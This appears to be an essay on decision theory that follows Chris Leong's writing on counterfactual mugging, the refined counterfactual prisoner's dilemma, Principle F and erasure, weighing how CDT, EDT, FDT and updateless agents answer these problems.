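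Leong was right about the payoffs. An agent whose policy is "refuse on the side I see and pay on the other" never pays, because she refuses on heads when she sees heads and on tails when she sees tails. The policy therefore doesn't get her $10,000 every time, as it might seem to. To refuse on heads and still get the $10,000, she must be someone who would actually pay on tails, so she must treat the two sides differently. But the author had found a gap in Leong's argument, which assumed that anyone who refuses after seeing heads would also refuse after seeing tails. This is plausible for an agent who refuses because she ignores counterfactuals, but the rules of the game don't guarantee it.

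### One dollar against a million

Years later, Leong revised the problem in *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner’s Dilemma*. He had hoped that a symmetric version of the mugging would make the issue easier to explain, but it had helped less than he expected. The new version is closer to an ordinary prisoner's dilemma and runs as follows:

1. Omega tosses a coin.
2. It predicts what you would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, writes the prediction down and seals it in an envelope.
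3. It explains the whole scenario to you, including how the coin landed.
4. It asks you for $1.
5. You pay or refuse.
6. It opens the envelope and, if the prediction is that you would have refused, does $1 million worth of damage to you.

An agent who always pays loses $1, and one who never pays loses $1 million. One who pays only on heads loses $1,000,001 on heads and nothing on tails. As before, refusing is slightly better once the prediction is fixed. Leong compared refusing to pressing a button that saves you a trivial sum and destroys a great deal in a world you don't care about. If you would press it whichever way the coin landed, you end up worse off in both worlds.

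He was challenging an assumption behind expected utility theory, which tells agents to weight the value of each outcome by its probability and choose the option with the highest total. Scott Garrabrant, Demski's co-author on *Embedded Agency*, had written that "the concept of expected utility maximization is a mistake". As far as he knew, every argument for it assumes that when an agent observes something, she stops caring about the possible worlds in which she would have observed something else. Leong found the remark in a post by Ihor Kendiukhov about the independence axiom, one of the principles from which theorists derive expected utility. Under this axiom, an agent who prefers one option to another should still prefer it when each is combined with the same chance of a third outcome.

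An updateless agent appears to violate this axiom in counterfactual mugging. On its own, keeping $100 is better than handing it over, but when each option is combined with an even chance of heads, she prefers to hand it over. However, the outcome on heads differs between the two combinations, because she receives $10,000 only if she would pay. One can therefore say that the axiom is at fault, or that it applies to whole policies and an updateless agent still obeys it. Leong's new problem doesn't settle which response is right, but it makes ignoring the other side of the coin harder to defend, at least for an agent who treats the prediction as fixed.

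With the new numbers, however, an EDT agent can justify paying even more easily by what happens in the actual world, still without needing to care about her counterfactual self. By the same calculation as before, she pays if doing so raises the probability of a favourable prediction by more than one in a million.

One commenter objected that Leong had turned a bribe into extortion. The commenter attributed to Yudkowsky the view that one should go along with bribes but refuse extortion, because going along with either encourages more of it. Leong thought this was a good point and added the stipulations that nobody will ever find out what you did, that Omega will never do anything similar again, and that you can't discourage it from making the threat. The last is the most important, because otherwise a predictor might leave alone anyone it expected to refuse, as the blackmailers in Schwarz's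 example tend to do.

Another commenter refused to pay because the world in which the coin landed the other way doesn't exist. "Every route to me getting punished goes through my non-existent alter," the commenter wrote. Leong added to the confusion by saying at one point that the damage occurs only in the hypothetical world, when by his own rules it happens to the actual player. Someone else explained more clearly that Omega's prediction is about a hypothetical choice but is itself an actual fact, already written down. It matches what the player does because both result from the same way of deciding. The commenter hadn't foreseen the punishment, even though announcing that they would refuse made it easy to foresee. They allowed that they might have misunderstood the problem, and Leong, who had been editing its wording during the discussion, added the list of steps.

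A different commenter asked why any of this should move defenders of CDT, who already know that CDT agents do badly in games against Omega. Leong gave no direct answer. A CDT agent can treat the envelope as she treats the closed box in Newcomb's problem. She may regret what is in it, but it was sealed before she chose, and refusing saves her a dollar.

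## The underlying dispute: which alternatives a decision may compare

An agent deciding whether to pay Omega compares what happens if she pays with what happens if she refuses. She will do only one of these, so she has to imagine the other, and she needs a rule for what else differs in the imagined case. Leong and the critic who would pay only in the symmetric problem agreed about the payoffs but disagreed about this rule.

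### Principle F

To make the refuser's objection more precise, Leong proposed what he called Principle F: if an agent knows a fact F before she decides, F must hold in every alternative she compares. In Nesov's problem, the agent knows the coin landed tails, so it lands tails in every alternative, and she refuses to pay.

The principle doesn't settle the symmetric problem. Suppose the coin lands heads. The agent's prize depends on what she would have done on tails, which she doesn't know yet. When she imagines refusing instead of paying, should she imagine that her response on tails changes too? Leong thought she shouldn't, which makes refusing the better choice. The critic thought she should, which makes paying better.

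Leong kept the responses independent because he preferred to erase what an agent knows about how she decides. If she knows that she always takes the most valuable option, only one act is consistent with what she knows, and she has nothing to compare it with. Erasing this knowledge lets us imagine someone who pays on heads and refuses on tails. Leong admitted that he was still somewhat confused.

The critic answered that, according to FDT, the two responses are very unlikely to differ. If identical twins play a prisoner's dilemma, one in a room with green walls and the other in a room with blue walls, we still expect both to cooperate or both to defect, because the colour doesn't influence how they decide. The critic thought the same was true of heads and tails. Similarly, *notes on can you control the past* argues that, to cooperate, two players need to share only the procedure that makes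 this decision, not a whole mind. They could still do quite different things if asked to draw a picture.

### Facts that depend on the decision

The critic also objected that Principle F treats all known facts alike, even though some of them depend logically on what the agent decides. In Parfit's hitchhiker, the rescue is such a fact, because it depends on the driver's prediction that the agent will pay. If we hold the rescue fixed and imagine her refusing, we describe an impossible world, in which the same decision procedure produces "pay" in the driver's prediction and "refuse" in the city. But Omega's coin lands the same way whatever she decides, so a world in which it lands tails and she refuses is possible.

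Read strictly, then, Principle F implies that the hitchhiker should keep her money, which many refusers would not accept. They can avoid this by holding fixed only the known facts that don't depend on the decision. An agent who does so, and who thinks her two responses would match, pays the driver and pays in the symmetric problem, but refuses in Nesov's. This is probably the best version of the refuser's view.

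Academic philosophers have a similar debate about agents who know in advance what their choices will bring about. In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow argues that such cases raise no new problems for CDT. He argues that some of the supposed problems are instead problems for the theory of subjunctive supposition, which concerns what would be true if one acted differently. The disagreement over Principle F is also about subjunctive supposition.

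### Asking for $200 on tails

Leong conceded to the critic because an agent may know that she will do the same thing on both sides without yet knowing what she will do. Paying and refusing then both remain open to her, and she can reasonably treat Omega's prediction as depending on which she does.

Leong's repair was to have Omega ask for $100 on heads but $200 on tails. A consistent agent who pays $100 on heads might still refuse to pay $200 on tails, so Leong suspected that she would have to think about her whole policy.

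| Policy | Heads, Omega asks for $100 | Tails, Omega asks for $200 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $9,900 | $9,800 | $9,850 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Pay on heads only | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Pay on tails only | $10,000 | −$200 | $4,900 |

The repair changes little with these numbers. On tails, an EDT agent now pays if doing so raises the probability of a favourable prediction by more than two percentage points rather than one. Almost anyone who believes at all in the link between paying and the prediction will pay on both heads and tails, and get what an updateless agent gets. Leong is right that paying $200 doesn't strictly follow from paying $100, but he needed a case in which the critic's reasoning goes wrong.

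A more lopsided version would serve him better. If Omega asked for $9,900 on tails, an agent who always paid would still come out $100 ahead on tails and $9,900 ahead on heads. But an EDT agent would pay on tails only if she thought that paying raised the probability of a favourable prediction by more than 99 percentage points. She could reasonably doubt that a decision about $9,900 is so closely tied to a decision about $100.

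How similar two decisions must be is also in dispute. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* considers players who use similar but not identical approximations of the same theory. Under an updateless form of EDT, they should cooperate as long as the approximations are similar enough, but under an updateless form of CDT they should defect, at least until someone refines the theory. Leong's repair may therefore be more of a problem for the critic, who described paying as "logically causing" the prize, than for someone who relies on evidence.

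### Four rules and two problems

Leong and his critic never directly compare their positions, but we can apply each rule to both problems. CDT changes only the act and holds Omega's prediction fixed.

| Rule for imagining alternatives | Nesov's problem | Symmetric problem |
|---|---|---|
| Change only the act | Refuse | Refuse |
| Principle F, with independent responses | Refuse | Refuse |
| Principle F, with linked responses | Refuse | Pay |
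| Compare whole policies, with the coin result set aside | Pay | Pay |

CDT and Principle F with independent responses give the same answers here, but they can differ in Newcomb's problem. There, the agent doesn't know what is in the closed box, so Principle F allows its contents to vary with her choice, and she can take one box.

Only the rule that sets the coin result aside leads her to pay in both problems. Comparing whole policies isn't enough, because if she keeps the coin result fixed, refusing is still the better policy in Nesov's problem, and in the symmetric problem she still refuses whichever side she sees. Leong concluded from the symmetric problem that we need to consider policies. To conclude that the agent should pay in Nesov's problem, he also needs a reason to set aside what she knows about the coin.

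### Raw counterfactuals and erasure

Eleven months before he asked about the mugging, Leong (2019), in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, distinguished two ways of imagining an alternative. A raw counterfactual is a fully consistent world, with a different past if the different act requires one. A decision counterfactual changes the act and leaves the past as it was. For example, if someone actually defects in a prisoner's dilemma, then in the decision counterfactual where he cooperates, he is the kind of person who defects until the moment of choice, when he "magically" cooperates.

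CDT uses decision counterfactuals, and Leong thought they usually work well enough. Nobody has the data to rewrite a person's whole past, and doing so would rarely change the answer. It does change the answer in Newcomb's problem, because the past that needs rewriting includes the prediction. If we compare raw counterfactuals, the one-boxer finds a full box and the two-boxer finds an empty one, so one-boxing is better.

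FDT comes closer to this, since it changes the agent's choice wherever something computes it. But it still requires the agent to consider what would follow if a mathematical function gave an output that it doesn't give. Leong proposed imagining a different function that does give that output and otherwise resembles the original, although he hadn't worked out which resemblances matter. In his criticism of FDT, Schwarz similarly suggested that an agent needn't suppose a mathematical falsehood when she could suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses differently. Such agents are possible, even if they don't follow FDT.

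Sometimes only one choice is consistent with what the agent knows. In Transparent Newcomb, the agent can see into both boxes, and a perfect predictor has put $1 million in one of them only if it predicted that she would take just that box on seeing the money. If she sees the million, she must be going to take one box, so she has no alternative to compare. Leong's solution was to erase some of what she knows, here what she will choose and that the box is full. The comparison is then between one-boxers, who see the million and get it, and two-boxers, who see an empty box and get $1,000 from the other box, so one-boxing is better.

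With erasure, we sometimes also have to compare policies. Suppose that one-boxers are later offered a choice of $1,000 or $2,000, and two-boxers a choice of nothing or $10 million. If we forget how the agent makes decisions, we can't say what one-boxing is worth, because some one-boxers will take $1,000 and others $2,000. Leong instead compared policies that cover all three choices. The best one-boxing policy earns $1,002,000 and the best two-boxing policy earns $10,001,000, so the agent should take both boxes here.

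### Does a predicted agent have a choice?

A commenter on Leong's question thought it made no sense to ask whether the agent should pay, because if Omega predicts her perfectly, she is a deterministic automaton who either will pay or won't, and her feeling of deciding changes nothing. The commenter thought it did make sense to ask which agents gain more expected value in the game.

Leong's account accepts most of this. He had written that an agent doesn't so much make a decision as implement one that was always going to happen. When someone raised the same objection to Transparent Newcomb, he replied that we can ask whether the agent chose best instead of what she should choose. To answer that, we forget what she will do and compare her with similar agents who do something else. His question is very close to the one the commenter was willing to ask.

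The objection also reaches far beyond Omega. Leong considered a plain choice between $5 and $10. An agent who knows that she maximizes her winnings can only take the $10, so she too has just one consistent option. He would have her forget everything about herself except that she takes the $5 with some probability *p* and the $10 otherwise. Her expected winnings are

5*p* + 10(1 − *p*) = 10 − 5*p*,

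which is highest when *p* is zero. It would be odd to conclude that there is nothing to be said for taking the $10 just because we knew she would.

Demski replied that choosing is just the computation that selects between alternatives, whether or not anyone can predict the result. He said we could program learning agents, let a predictor simulate them exactly, and see the one-boxers do better. The commenter agreed that this was possible, but argued that only the programmer has a choice, since the predictor's knowledge doesn't extend to the programmer. Even if that is right, the programmer still has to decide whether the agent should pay.

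### What could justify erasing the coin result?

Leong erased information in Transparent Newcomb because otherwise only one alternative was left. Nesov's problem already has two, since the agent can pay or refuse on tails without contradiction, and Leong himself wrote that cases with several consistent alternatives don't require erasure. By that standard, the agent can keep its knowledge that the coin landed tails, and it should refuse. Erasing that knowledge would seem to support paying, because heads would count again and paying would be worth $4,950.

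In his treatment of Transparent Newcomb, he also switched from asking how things go for the agent who sees a million to asking how they go for the agent at the end of the game, whatever she saw. The switch is fairly harmless there, because no two-boxer ever sees a full box. In the mugging, the same switch would mean counting the winnings of someone who sees heads, and the refuser is asking why she should count them.

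Pointing to the higher average would be circular, as Leong told Demski. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* offers another possible reason, describing updatelessness as a "meta-commitment". An agent can't foresee every problem she will face, so she commits in advance to act in each one as she would have wanted to commit to acting, had she known about it at the time. Like Demski's argument, this gives an agent a reason to pay only if she made the commitment before she learned how the coin landed.

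By the time he asked about the mugging, Leong already had doubts about erasure. In *Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing*, he decided that it had been misleading to say the agent forgets the full box. He preferred to relax the assumption that she sees a full box, so that either she sees one or the predictor simulates her seeing one. A commenter had written a short program in which two-boxing is consistent. Leong didn't dispute the program, but said that one must still justify treating it as the same problem. He thought the choice of which assumption to relax was a matter of social convention, not mathematics.

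He developed this in *Counterfactuals as a matter of Social Convention*, on 30 November 2019. If we read in a puzzle that a box "contains $1 million", we can't be sure whether this holds in every alternative. If we read that the box contains either nothing or $1 million, and in this case $1 million, we take the first part as a rule of the game and the second as a fact about this play. Perhaps we can work out what to erase from the puzzle's wording, without any further theory.

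Nesov's wording follows the second pattern, since it describes a fair coin that could have landed either way and in this case landed tails. This is some reason to treat tails as a fact about one play, which other alternatives needn't share. But a refuser can agree that the puzzle describes both sides of the coin and still wonder why she should spend money because of the side that didn't come up. A convention can settle what the question means without giving her a reason to pay. Leong himself found it puzzling that a good decision could be a matter of convention, and promised to address this in a later post.

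### Fair comparisons

Leong's 2020 post *What makes counterfactuals comparable?* asks when it is fair to compare counterfactuals, which he hoped would be easier to answer than what counterfactuals are. Suppose researchers give aspirin to one group and nothing to another, and the aspirin group reports less pain. If the aspirin group was healthy and most of the other group had cancer, the researchers learn very little about aspirin. A defender of CDT can make the same complaint about Newcomb's problem, since the one-boxer had $1 million in the closed box and the two-boxer didn't.

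Leong saw that CDT satisfies this demand almost trivially, because it compares acts that have exactly the same past. But requiring identical pasts rules out nearly every rival to CDT before the argument begins. One could instead reject the demand and require only that the agent have the same information in both alternatives before she learns what she does. Leong thought this weaker requirement might justify EDT.

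The aspirin test doesn't settle whether an agent should pay in counterfactual mugging. It would rule out comparing payers who saw heads with refusers who saw tails, but nobody had proposed that comparison. Comparing all payers with all refusers is fair, because each group sees heads half the time, and it favours payers. Comparing only those who see tails is also fair, because everyone in both groups has had the same bad luck, but it favours refusers.

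A commenter called Vojta defined two scenarios as comparable, given a model of the world and a history of observations, if both are possible in the model and consistent with the observations. This is close to Principle F. Once the agent has observed tails, she can compare paying on tails with refusing on tails, but she can't compare either with a heads scenario, which is inconsistent with what she has seen.

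Vojta allowed for exceptions, because people reason about things they know to be false. Sometimes they replace what they observed with something else, and sometimes they relax the model, usually in ways others would share. Someone who knows that May has 31 days will readily imagine a May with 30, but not one with 370. Leong thought relaxing the model sounded like erasure, which he had moved away from because people don't construct counterfactuals only by erasing information. He found replacing the observations more promising. A payer could replace "the coin landed tails" with "the coin has not landed yet", but Vojta's definition includes no rule for when she should.

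Leong had come to suspect that several properties make people more or less willing to accept an alternative as valid, and that each person decides how much weight to give each property. He compared this to how mathematicians extended the idea of number from the counting numbers to fractions, zero and negative numbers, by a convention that wasn't arbitrary. If he is right, a payer and a refuser might agree on every property of the alternatives and still weigh those properties differently.

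### The 2022 prize

At the start of 2022 Leong offered $1,000 for the best post on the idea that we can understand counterfactuals only by using counterfactuals. In *$1000 USD prize* he began by rejecting the philosopher David Lewis's view that other possible worlds are as real as ours. Counterfactuals must then be at least partly a human construction. They might be an unavoidable part of how people make sense of the world, in which case we can study them only while using them. Or people might have adopted them because they are useful. But showing that they are useful also requires counterfactuals, because we have to imagine adopting other ways of thinking and how each would do in various circumstances.

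Leong considered the reply that counterfactuals can need other counterfactuals to justify them and still be intelligible without them. He answered that without the concept we could manipulate the symbols but not understand what we were doing. He added that even describing the procedure would require saying something like "if given this string of symbols, do that". But an instruction about what to do when a string arrives is an ordinary conditional. We need a counterfactual only to say what the program would have done with a string that never arrived, though that is the sort of thing Omega predicts.

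One commenter doubted that a general account of counterfactuals would help, because the question of which counterfactuals matter to a decision belongs to decision theory. This seems right for counterfactual mugging. Even if Leong is right about the circularity, the agent still wouldn't know whether to treat the result of the coin flip as fixed.

TailCalled, the winner, argued in *Some thoughts on “The Nature of Counterfactuals”* that people made up counterfactuals but not causality. Evolution produces many organisms with slightly different DNA, and real causes determine what happens to them, so evolution approximates a counterfactual comparison without anyone imagining one. If Omega played its game with a large population and the richest players had the most offspring, selection would favour payers, who earn more on average over many tosses. But a player who met Omega only once and saw tails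 would still be $100 poorer for having inherited the disposition to pay.
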